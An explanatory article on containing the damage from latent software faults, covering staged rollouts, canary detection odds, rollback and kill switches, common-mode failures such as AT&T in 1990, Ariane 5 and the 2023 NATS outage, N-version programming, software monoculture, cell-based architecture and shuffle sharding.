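# Limiting blast radius when latent software failures escape detection

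## Latent faults, staged rollouts and blast radius

Blast radius is the share of users, machines or actions that one failure can harm before someone stops it. Companies test software before release, and many also release it gradually, but some faults get past both because the condition that triggers them has not yet occurred. Engineers who limit blast radius assume that a few such faults will always get through, and try to keep the damage small when one takes effect. This matters most when many copies of one program are running, as with a cloud service, a security product on office computers, or an AI model that one company serves to millions of people. The subject became widely known through the outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in July 2024, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC, 2024) cited to show that a bad update can have worldwide effects.

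### Faults and triggers

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the bad internal state that the fault produces. A failure happens when the error reaches users and the service they get is no longer correct. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and the input that activates it is called its activation pattern.

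The plainer words are latent fault and trigger. A latent fault is a defect already present in running software that does nothing until a particular condition occurs, and the trigger is that condition: an input, a configuration, a date or a sequence of events. (Avižienis and colleagues keep the word "latent" for errors that no check has detected, so the usage differs slightly from theirs.)

A program that computes an average by dividing by the number of items in a list works until it receives an empty list. A tester who thinks of that case will find the fault quickly, but the faults that survive testing tend to be harder to find. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, and engineers often cannot reproduce them even after seeing the damage. Testing with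 more artificial traffic is of limited help. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, warns that such traffic runs through most of the code but reaches too few of the states the system can be in.

### Releasing in stages

A fleet is all the machines, or all the copies of a program, that one operator runs or updates. Operators change a fleet through code updates, which replace the program, and content updates, which change data or configuration that the installed program reads. This content might be a list of known viruses, a limit on requests or a setting that turns a feature on.

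A content update can trigger an old fault in the code, even though it leaves the program unchanged and so can look safer than a code update. In Google's experience, pushes of programs or configuration set off a majority of incidents. In their joint guidance, *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's ACSC therefore tell manufacturers to put both code and configuration changes through defined phases.

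The usual way to limit blast radius is a staged rollout, which delivers a change to successively larger groups with a check before each step. The first small group is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. The rest of the fleet, still on the old version, serves as the control. In an example from Google, a bad release causes 20% of the requests it handles to fail. Releasing it everywhere at once would therefore make 20% of all requests fail, compared with 1% if it went only to a canary handling 5% of the traffic.

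A health gate is an automatic check between stages for errors, delays or crashes, and it must pass before the rollout continues. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the one Google built, which at the time evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It takes measurements from the canary and the control over the same period, at least five minutes in practice, and runs a statistical test on each pair to check, for example, whether the canary's crash rate or share of failed requests is significantly higher. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails, and the rollout tool receives only a PASS or FAIL. The gate measures only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether the service is healthy in an absolute sense.

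Some harm takes a while to show, so operators add bake time, a waiting period in which they watch a change before releasing it more widely. A 2020 article by the engineer Clare Liguori, which Amazon's cloud business submitted to the US standards agency (AWS, 2021), gives typical figures. Amazon's release system waits at least one hour after the first machine or so in each group, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. A change reaches the whole world in four or five business days. The system can also require a minimum amount of use before it moves on, such as 100 requests of a certain type.

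### What a canary can miss

How likely is a canary to reveal a given fault? Suppose the fault fires with probability *p* on each request, independently, and the canary handles *n* requests. The chance that it fires at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*), when *p* is small.

If a fault occurs once in a million requests and a canary handles 500,000, *np* is 0.5 and the chance that the fault occurs at least once during the canary is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million requests. With a minimum of 100 requests, as in Liguori's example, the chance reaches 95% only for faults that occur in at least about 3% of requests.

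Even 39% overstates the chance of detection, because one failed request among half a million will not fail a health gate. Services produce some errors all the time, and if the gate needed three occurrences to tell the fault from that background, the chance would drop to about 1.4%. If the canary is 5% of the fleet, full release brings ten million requests in the same length of time, and about ten failures. Those failures hardly matter for a shopping site, but they matter a good deal if each one corrupts a database or crashes a machine that cannot restart.

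The formula also holds only if the canary's traffic resembles the rest of the traffic. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour probably won't trigger them. For such a fault, *p* is then close to zero, whatever its value at the daily peak.

At the extreme, the trigger does not exist yet during the rollout. It may be a future date or a configuration value that nobody has sent. In this case *p* is exactly zero, so the chance of detection is also zero, regardless of the number of requests, the bake time or the size of the canary.

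Canaries are still useful. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimated they could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. That is a large gain from one technique, but the other three quarters need other safeguards. Google's *Testing for Reliability* says a canary "isn't really a test", since it only exposes new code to whatever live traffic happens to arrive.

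### When the trigger arrives

Faults differ in when their triggers arrive, and the timing largely decides which defenses work.

*Immediate faults* appear as soon as a change goes live, because ordinary traffic triggers them. Staged rollouts are very good at catching them. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes the system that monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud, reports that most catastrophic problems there appeared within an hour of the rollout.

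*Delayed faults* take hours or days to appear. A program that leaks memory, never giving back what it has finished using, runs normally until the machine has none left. Other faults appear only when a customer does something unusual, such as opening a specific directory. Li and colleagues show one fault that their system detected more than 32 hours after deployment, long after a 12-hour bake would have ended. The affected machines were thinly scattered, with no spike. They ran two analyses side by side, a quick one covering the hour before and after each deployment and a slower one covering 30 days. The longer window makes it harder to work out which deployment to blame. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several in one day, so by the time a delayed fault appears, many deployments could have caused it.

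A staged rollout can still catch a delayed fault if the delay starts when each machine gets the update, as with a memory leak. The canary machines are updated first, so they fail first, and a slow enough rollout can be halted before the update spreads widely.

*Simultaneous-trigger faults* give no such warning. The faulty code has already reached the whole fleet, perhaps months earlier, when a single event triggers the fault on every machine at nearly the same time, such as a date arriving or an operator sending the same new configuration everywhere. The code's staged rollout is over, so it no longer offers any protection. A health gate that compares canary with control doesn't help either, because both groups fail together and the difference between them stays near zero. Google recommends also checking absolute measures of health, partly because the two groups can change in tandem, but these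 measures will reveal the fault only after it has affected the whole fleet.

Operators can make a latent fault behave like an immediate one only when they send the trigger themselves, which rules out triggers such as dates. If they stage content as carefully as code, the canary receives the trigger first.

### Rollback, kill switches and the two planes

Once a fault has caused a failure, the quickest remedy is usually rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version or configuration. Ideally this is the most recent one that the operator believes to be safe, known as the last known good. AWS explains that at Amazon, an alarm on failed requests, slow responses or overloaded machines automatically starts a rollback if a deployment is in progress, often before the engineer on call has begun to look. Rollback suits a fault that arrived with the latest change. If the fault has been in the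 code for a year, last week's version contains it too, but reverting still works if the trigger was a recent configuration that the operator can withdraw.

A kill switch is a control prepared in advance that quickly turns off a feature, rule or system while leaving the installed version in place. AWS describes the common form, a configuration option that lets an operator disable one feature without rolling back the software around it. Users lose the feature while it is off. Google engineers who built several such controls into one product launch called them "Make-children-cry switches", according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*.

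In large services, both remedies usually reach the machines through the control plane. The term comes from network routers, as AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains. A router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud service, the control plane handles configuration and administration, such as starting a new virtual machine (a rented computer simulated in software), and the data plane handles users' traffic.

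Amazon designs its services so that the data plane can survive without the control plane. AWS's *Static stability* explains that control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes, so the data plane keeps its existing state and continues working when the control plane fails. The team described in *On building scalable control planes* (All Things Distributed, 2026) treated it as almost a mantra that running virtual machines must keep working whatever happens to the control plane. This design limits the harm when a control plane stops, but it helps less when a control plane keeps working and delivers a bad configuration to every machine it manages.

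### A simple model of harm

Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, lists three ways to spare users: make incidents rarer, shorter or less severe. Testing and review mostly make them rarer. For the damage from a single incident, a rough product is enough:

**harm = exposed units × rate of harm per unit × time to detect and stop**

Blast radius can be counted in machines, customers or actions, and it also depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose a fault reaches all 100,000 machines in a fleet and makes each one fail one request a minute. Six million requests fail if engineers take an hour to stop it, but only 100,000 fail if they take a minute. Tang calls this time dimension the "temporal blast radius" in *Blast Radius Reduction for large-scale distributed systems*.

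Operators can also shrink the first term by dividing the service into cells, which are complete, independent copies that each serve some of the users. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship and gives the example of a service with ten cells, where a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. In the example above, a fault that stays in one of ten equal cells affects 600,000 requests over the hour, or 10,000 if engineers also stop it within a minute.

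Software diversity can also limit how many machines a single fault reaches. Many parties relying on the same software form a monoculture, in which one fault can reach all of them. If half the machines ran a different program without the fault, only the other half would fail. This protection depends on the two programs failing independently. If they fail together more often than they would by chance, engineers call this correlated failure.

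| Measure | What it reduces | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Exposed units | The trigger occurs before the rollout ends |
| Cells | Exposed units | The fault or its trigger stays inside one cell |
| Diversity | Share of exposed units that fail together | The alternatives do not have the same fault |
| Rollback | Time to stop | A safe earlier version exists and machines can load it |
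| Kill switch | Time to stop | Someone built it beforehand, and the command gets through |

A small canary reduces exposure but also leaves less evidence of a fault. In Google's example, the canary has a 20% error rate, but monitoring that covers only the service as a whole shows 1%, which may pass for ordinary noise. SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* summarizes an article in which the engineer Lorin Hochstein raises the same concern, that a slow rollout can obscure a problem. An operator who has separate measurements for the canary largely avoids this.

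In the product, harm is also proportional to exposure, which is mostly right. Google finds that the harm from most bugs grows in line with user traffic. The exceptions are faults in which one request damages data that later requests read. The harm from these can grow faster than traffic, and the damaged data remains after the rollback.

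## Identical systems that failed together, 1986–2023

Engineers often protect important equipment with a spare that takes over when the first unit fails. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both on the same day is 1 in 1,000,000. Independence is a fair assumption for parts that wear out, because a power supply burning out in one unit doesn't affect the power supply in the other.

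Software doesn't wear out. If both units run the same program and receive the same input, a fault that stops one will normally stop the other, and the chance of losing both is back to about 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The spare still protects against broken hardware, which is usually why someone installed it, but gives almost no protection against a latent software fault.

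### The AT&T network, January 1990

In 1990 the American telephone company AT&T carried over 70% of the country's long-distance traffic through 114 large computerized switches. It had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down, as Burke explains in *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995). In mid-December 1989 it loaded new software into all 114. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints the explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave a trade magazine a week after the collapse:

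1. On the afternoon of January 15, a piece of equipment at the New York switch developed a fault. The switch sent its neighbors a message that it was taking no more calls, and spent four to six seconds resetting the equipment.
2. It then began sending calls again. Under the old software it would first have announced that it was back. Under the new software, the first call message was itself the announcement, and each neighbor that received one began updating its records.
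3. Some neighbors received a second call message before they had finished updating. The software could not handle this, and the neighbor shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
4. When that neighbor recovered, it too began sending call messages, which set off the same failure in the switches connected to it.

According to BTW Media, which summarizes AT&T's own technical account, two messages had to arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other to trigger the fault. Each switch had a duplicate processor that took over when the first one reset, but it ran the same software and was exposed to the same traffic, so another closely spaced pair could stop it too. The spare switches elsewhere in the network had the same fault, and recovery kept producing new triggers for it.

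About half of long-distance calls failed to connect for much of that afternoon and night (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*). Engineers stabilized the network after about nine hours by reducing the signaling traffic between switches, and restored the previous program the next day. Burke traces the fault to a single misplaced "break" statement, which made the program skip the rest of a block and then overwrite its own data. BTW Media cautions that this detail comes from later accounts and that the public has never seen the code.

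By then the new software had run on every switch for about a month, including the busy Christmas season. Few operators would have chosen a longer bake time, and a staged rollout that finished within that month would have made no difference.

### Ariane 5, June 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The two systems had identical hardware and software, according to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry.

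The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the number was too large, so the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

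The code came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. It was part of a function that aligns the unit before lift-off and serves no purpose in flight. Ariane 4's engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The fault stayed dormant on Ariane 4 because that rocket's path kept the number small. Ariane 5 triggered it by building up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

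The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but nobody checked this against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The inquiry concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

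Lions and the board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures" for the design that let a navigation unit switch itself off in flight. Shutting a unit down and using the spare is sensible if its hardware has broken. Here both units were physically healthy, and the board thought they could have continued to send their best estimates. It recommended that no sensor ever stop sending them, and that engineers assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct.

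### UK air traffic control, August 2023

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom, kept its two flight-plan computers in separate equipment rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. But both ran the same software on the same type of hardware, as a panel found in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

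The software had to find the part of each route that crosses UK airspace. At 8:32 on August 28, 2023, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because the European planning system had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. That code appeared in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted Deauville as the exit, which produced a route that left UK airspace long before entering it.

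The primary computer detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected too. The sequence took less than 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 on a busy day. No safety incidents occurred, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

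Restarting the computers did not help because the system that delivered the flight plans removed a plan from its queue only after successful processing. The plan that had triggered the failure stayed at the front and stopped the software again each time it reconnected. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The company estimated that it then found the solution within half an hour.

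NATS's investigation listed six conditions that had to occur together, and pointed out that the system had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without meeting them. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 software contained a separate check that would have sent this plan to staff and carried on with the rest. Frequentis Comsoft had left the check out when it substantially rewrote the program in 2021, so the millions of plans processed before then provide little evidence about the version that failed.

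The panel and NATS disagreed about whether the computers should have shut down. NATS argued that shutting down was the safest response, because the software could not determine whether the problem lay in one plan or many. The panel thought the system should have been designed to set the plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft conceded that, with hindsight, the backup should not have received a plan that had already stopped the primary. Withholding the plan would have been much cheaper than adding a second program, but it would work only if the primary could identify the input that stopped it.

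### Drives that fail at the same age

In November 2019, HPE, a maker of business computers, warned customers that certain solid-state drives would fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation unless they installed new firmware, the software built into the drive (HPE, 2019). Neither the drive nor its data would be recoverable after the failure, which would come at 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours, according to StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs*. The number of hours is one more than 32,767, the limit that also stopped Ariane 5's units, which suggests that a 16-bit counter of operating hours exceeded its maximum value.

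Storage systems commonly spread data across several drives so that losing one or two does no harm. This works when drives fail at different times. But people tend to install and switch on a set of drives together, so their counters all reach the limit at about the same time. ServeTheHome made this point about a similar fault that occurred at 40,000 hours, and warned that mixing two affected models in one set would not help.

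A canary would not have revealed the defect for more than three years. Operators who had bought their drives at different times had the best chance of a warning, because the oldest drives would fail first and leave time to update the others. In this case, staggering when drives enter service limits the blast radius even though every drive has the same defect.

### Programs that different teams write

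One remedy for the shared failures of identical software is N-version programming. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to the success of duplicate hardware, but notes that the benefit depends on how far design faults in the versions cause independent failures.

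In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They took 27 versions of one program, written at two universities, and ran each on a million test inputs. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption.

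Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that the critics had misdescribed it. They had tested whether failures are statistically independent, which is a narrower question than whether several versions are better than one. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later examined the faults themselves and concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would not do much to reduce correlated failures. (Now that AI has made code cheap to write, people are trying many-version experiments again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.)

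How can teams that never communicate produce programs that fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had given an explanation the year before: some inputs are harder than others, for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version picked at random, from all those that teams might write, fails on input x. Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, one version fails with probability E[θ]. Two independently written versions both fail with probability

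E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each team has a 10% chance of getting a hard input wrong, and nobody fails on the others. One version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 inputs. Two versions can fail together only on the hard inputs, so they do so on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent across all inputs, but a tenth of the rate for two identical copies.

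Voting among three versions helps less. At least two of the three fail on 2.8% of the hard inputs, or about 1 in 3,600 of all inputs, which is only 3.6 times better than using one version. Voting makes failure slightly more likely on inputs so hard that most teams get them wrong. If each version has a 60% chance of error on an input, two or more of the three fail about 65% of the time.

The UK failure looks like a hard input in this sense. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but Frequentis Comsoft found the code more complex than expected and missed that step. A second team working from the same document might well have missed it too. For Ariane 5, a second team would have received the same specification, which omitted the trajectory. Diversity can still help when two versions share a fault. NATS's 2018 and 2021 programs both lacked the duplicate-name step, but only the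 later one would have stopped.

### The monoculture argument of 2003

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy that depends on one product. In September 2003 seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group. *CyberInsecurity* argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly magnified security risks because one blow could disrupt every critical system that relied on its software, and that the "goal must be to break the monoculture" (reprinted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003).

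Many of the replies were about cost. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) accepted that mixed desktops might survive a rare catastrophe better, but argued that patching and careful configuration also reduce the risk, and that a company with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Aucsmith, answering Geer in a security magazine, compared computers to aircraft. Airlines standardize their fleets because that makes them cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Three years later, most businesses still took this view, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

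Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later doubted the case. In *Software Monoculture*, published on Schneier on Security, he argued that one system secured by experts is far safer than two run by people with less expertise. He added that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the millions of genomes in nature, and that a mixed network can be less secure because attackers can target its weakest part.

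That last objection is much stronger for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker chooses where to strike, while a latent fault takes effect wherever its trigger occurs. For accidents, two systems that don't share the fault are much better than one, since a hospital that keeps half its computers running may still be able to treat patients.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) favors keeping a monoculture but adding automated diversity, in which tools vary the internal details of each copy so that one attack won't work on all of them. This compromise keeps most of the savings from standardization, but the copies would still share logic errors, such as the one that confused Deauville with Devil's Lake.

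The replies about cost also mostly considered a single company, while Geer and colleagues were writing about society. A society can have diverse software without any company running two systems, if different companies choose different ones. But no company has much reason to choose a less popular system for everyone else's benefit. NATS uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that the cost of developing, integrating and assuring it was the main constraint on using more. When the flight-plan computers failed, airlines bore about £65 million of the loss.

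## Dividing a service into cells

Running a second program is expensive, so cloud companies mostly limit blast radius by dividing a service into cells that all run the same program. Each cell receives only its own users' requests, so a request that crashes one cell doesn't reach the others. NATS's backup computer, by contrast, failed because it received the same flight plan as the primary.

Large cloud companies developed this approach in the 2010s. By 2012 Microsoft had grouped the servers of its Azure cloud into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own management software, according to its *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012*. In 2013 Amazon began work on Physalia, which stores configuration for the disks that its cloud customers rent. According to *Millions of tiny databases* (2020), Physalia's designers soon realized that they wanted millions of databases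 rather than one.

### The parts of a cell-based service

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes the usual design. Each request carries a partition key, such as a customer number. A router reads the key and passes the request to the right cell, and ideally does nothing else. Each cell has its own servers and database, and shares no data with other cells. A control plane creates cells and moves customers between them, but requests do not pass through it.

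The partition key should divide the work so that few requests need more than one cell. A customer number does this well if customers mostly use their own data. For a customer too big for any cell, AWS suggests adding another value to the key so that the customer's work can be split.

The router also needs a rule that assigns keys to cells. A simple one converts the key to a number, divides it by the number of cells and uses the remainder to pick the cell. This spreads customers evenly, but going from ten cells to eleven changes the remainder for ten keys in every eleven, and those customers have to move. A common alternative sorts keys into tens of thousands of small buckets and keeps a table of which cell holds each bucket. Adding an eleventh cell then moves only about one bucket in eleven. AWS also recommends a list of exceptions, which lets an operator send a troublesome customer to a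 cell of its own.

Operators release new software to one or a few cells at a time. This limits data damage better than an ordinary canary release does. Canary machines often share a database with the rest of the fleet, so they can corrupt everyone's records, whereas a cell can corrupt only its own.

A fault confined to one of ten equal cells reaches only a tenth of the users, but whether this reduces total harm depends on what triggers the fault. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* points out that a service with *n* cells might have *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact. This is true of mishaps that strike each cell separately, such as a botched repair, and the main benefit then is that an outage rarely affects all users at once. But if the trigger is a harmful request from one customer, dividing the service does not create more such customers, so the expected harm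 falls to about a tenth.

### Why cells have a maximum size

A cell-based service grows by adding cells. Each cell stays below a fixed size, partly because size itself can trigger latent failures. Engineers can test a cell at the largest size it will ever reach, which is rarely affordable for a whole service.

In February 2017 an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, the company's storage service. Two subsystems then needed a full restart. Amazon had not fully restarted either in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since, so the restart took longer than expected. The outage lasted more than four hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* says cells let teams test recovery thoroughly even for the largest services, and that the S3 team brought forward its plan to divide one of the two subsystems further.

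Without a firm size limit, a cell can grow large enough to trigger a latent fault. This happened in June 2023 to Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short programs for customers and was already divided into cells. While adding machines for ordinary daytime traffic, one cell in Northern Virginia passed a size no cell had reached before, which triggered a latent fault. The cell could no longer use new capacity, and its customers had errors and delays for about two hours. According to AWS, other Lambda cells were unaffected. AWS then set out to keep every cell within a well-tested size, a limit that would have prevented the outage even with the fault still in the code.

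AWS gives no general figure for cell size because the best size depends on the service. Going from ten cells to 100 cuts the share of customers in each from 10% to 1%, and smaller cells are easier to test. But a cell has to be big enough for the largest single workload, and bigger cells waste less capacity.

### Shuffle sharding

When Amazon built Route 53, its service for translating web names into numerical addresses, it found a way to get more isolation from the same number of machines. Attackers often flood such services with traffic aimed at one customer. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example with eight servers, or workers.

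If all eight workers serve everyone, one customer's harmful request can crash them all, since each retry takes it to another worker. Dividing them into four fixed pairs stops this at two workers, and a quarter of the customers lose service. Shuffle sharding instead gives each customer a random pair. There are (8 × 7)/2 = 28 possible pairs, and they overlap. Suppose the harmful customer has workers 1 and 4. Any other customer then has

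- the same pair, with probability 1/28 (3.6%)
- exactly one of the two workers, with probability 12/28 (43%)
- neither of them, with probability 15/28 (54%).

Only the 3.6% lose both workers, so the damage is a seventh of what it would be with fixed pairs. This reduction depends entirely on retries. Without them, the 43% who lost one worker would see about half their requests fail. The total would be 1/28 + ½ × 12/28, or a quarter of all requests, the same as with fixed pairs, because two of the eight workers are down either way. Shuffle sharding spreads the loss over more customers, and retries can then repair most of it because nearly everyone still has a working worker.

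The effect grows quickly with more workers. Choosing 5 workers from 100 gives 75,287,520 combinations. *AWS Shuffle Sharding* (2019) reproduces the percentages below from an Amazon talk. The counts behind them come from C(5, *j*) × C(95, 5 − *j*), the number of combinations that share exactly *j* workers with a given customer, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

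| Workers shared with the harmful customer | Combinations | Share of other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,940,519 | 77% |
| 1 | 15,917,725 | 21% |
| 2 | 1,384,150 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 44,650 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 475 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0000013% |

The often-quoted last row assumes that customers keep retrying until they have tried all five of their workers. If five of the 100 workers are down, 5% of requests fail on the first try. A second try on a different worker reduces this to 5/100 × 4/99, or 0.2%, and a third to about 0.006%. With 20 fixed groups of five, 5% of customers would lose service completely, however many times they retried.

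Retries also move work onto the surviving workers. In the example with eight workers, if customers are equally busy and spread evenly over the pairs, each of the six surviving workers gets about 29% more traffic. If they lack that much spare capacity, they may fail too.

Giving each customer more workers has a similar drawback. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*, an earlier article, suggests four workers out of eight and puts the impact at 1 in 1,680. That figure counts each set of four workers once for every order in which they could be picked. The correct figure is 1 in 70. This is still better than the 1 in 28 for two workers, but each harmful customer now takes down half the workers, and the other half must carry almost twice their normal load.

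Random assignment also leaves a few customers sharing most of their workers with a harmful customer. If a million customers each had 5 of 100 workers, about six would share four workers with the harmful customer. An operator who records all assignments can check each new assignment against the rest and reject it if it overlaps too much with any of them. Route 53 gives each customer's domain 4 of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and ensures that no two domains share more than two. Every other domain therefore keeps at least two working servers when one domain is attacked.

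Shuffle sharding differs from using cells because its groups of workers overlap, while cells must not overlap. AWS recommends using it inside a cell. It is harder to use for databases because each customer's data would have to be on every worker in that customer's group.

### What cells cost

A service with 30 servers can divide them among its cells, so it need not double the number of machines. But each cell needs its own spare capacity for busy periods, because it can't use idle capacity in other cells. Some resources are also hard to divide. Tang asks whether a 100 GB cache, a store of frequently used data, can be split among 100 cells with 1 GB each. If all customers use the same data, each cell might need the full 100 GB.

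Moving a customer is slow and delicate. The operator copies the data to the new cell, makes that copy the official one, redirects the customer's requests and finally deletes the old data. Requests keep arriving throughout, and the router and both cells must agree on which cell handles each one. AWS advises building this mechanism from the start, before any customer outgrows a cell. Engineers must also deploy to and monitor perhaps a hundred copies of the service instead of one, which takes a lot of automation. Tang concludes that cells are definitely not for small systems.

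All the cells still share a router, and its failure can make every cell unreachable. This happened in November 2020 to Kinesis, Amazon's data-streaming service. Its back end was divided into many cells, but a single fleet of many thousands of front-end servers routed requests to all of them. Each front-end server kept a thread, a small running task, for every other server in the fleet. When Amazon added a few servers, every server in the fleet exceeded an operating system limit on threads at once. The servers could no longer build their maps of the back end, so they couldn't route requests to it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) reports that Amazon was already dividing the front end into cells but had not finished. Kinesis took about 17 hours to recover fully, partly because engineers could restart only a few hundred servers an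 hour.

A failed cell can also affect far more customers than its size suggests if other services depend on it. Amazon reserves some Kinesis cells for its own services, and in July 2024 one of these failed for several hours under an unusual workload. All other Kinesis cells worked normally, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* lists seven other Amazon services that the failure disrupted, including Lambda and the service that collects customers' logs.

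### Results at Airbnb and Slack

Companies publish many designs for cells but few measurements of what they achieved. Some of the best figures come from the rental company Airbnb, where one gateway handles more than 70% of API requests. The gateway ran code from about 600 internal modules in one shared environment, and a single bad query could take it down in 10 to 15 seconds. *Sharding a GraphQL Gateway for Blast Radius Reduction* (Zhang and Sahin, 2026) describes how Airbnb split the gateway into 30 groups of servers and assigned each type of query to two of them. There are 435 possible pairs, so any two types of query have about a 0.2% chance of sharing both groups.

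The time needed to contain a problem fell from about three hours to about ten minutes, but only after Airbnb added rules that let operators block a harmful query or move it to a separate group of servers. With shuffle sharding alone, containment still took hours, though most other queries kept working in the meantime. Zhang and Sahin express that benefit only as the probability of a collision. The drawback was an extra component that every request passes through.

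The messaging company Slack moved to cells after an outage in June 2021, when a faulty network link cut off one of the data center zones it used. Users noticed because servers in every zone relied on servers in the others. Over a year and a half, Slack rearranged its most critical services so that servers mostly talk only to others in the same zone. Operators can now drain a failing zone by sending its users to other zones. Slack wanted draining to take less than five minutes, and the instruction to drain spreads within seconds. Operators can then return as little as 1% of traffic to test whether the zone has recovered. Slack reported these speeds but not whether its outages became rarer or shorter.

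Draining works well for a broken network link, but it would be dangerous if users' requests triggered the failure, because operators would be sending those requests to a healthy zone. AWS designs its cells mainly to limit such harm and does not intend them to take over one another's users.

### Triggers that reach every cell

Cells normally run the same code, so, like identical backups, they can all fail together when the trigger is not confined to one cell's users. Such a trigger could be a date, a shared piece of data or an automatic update.

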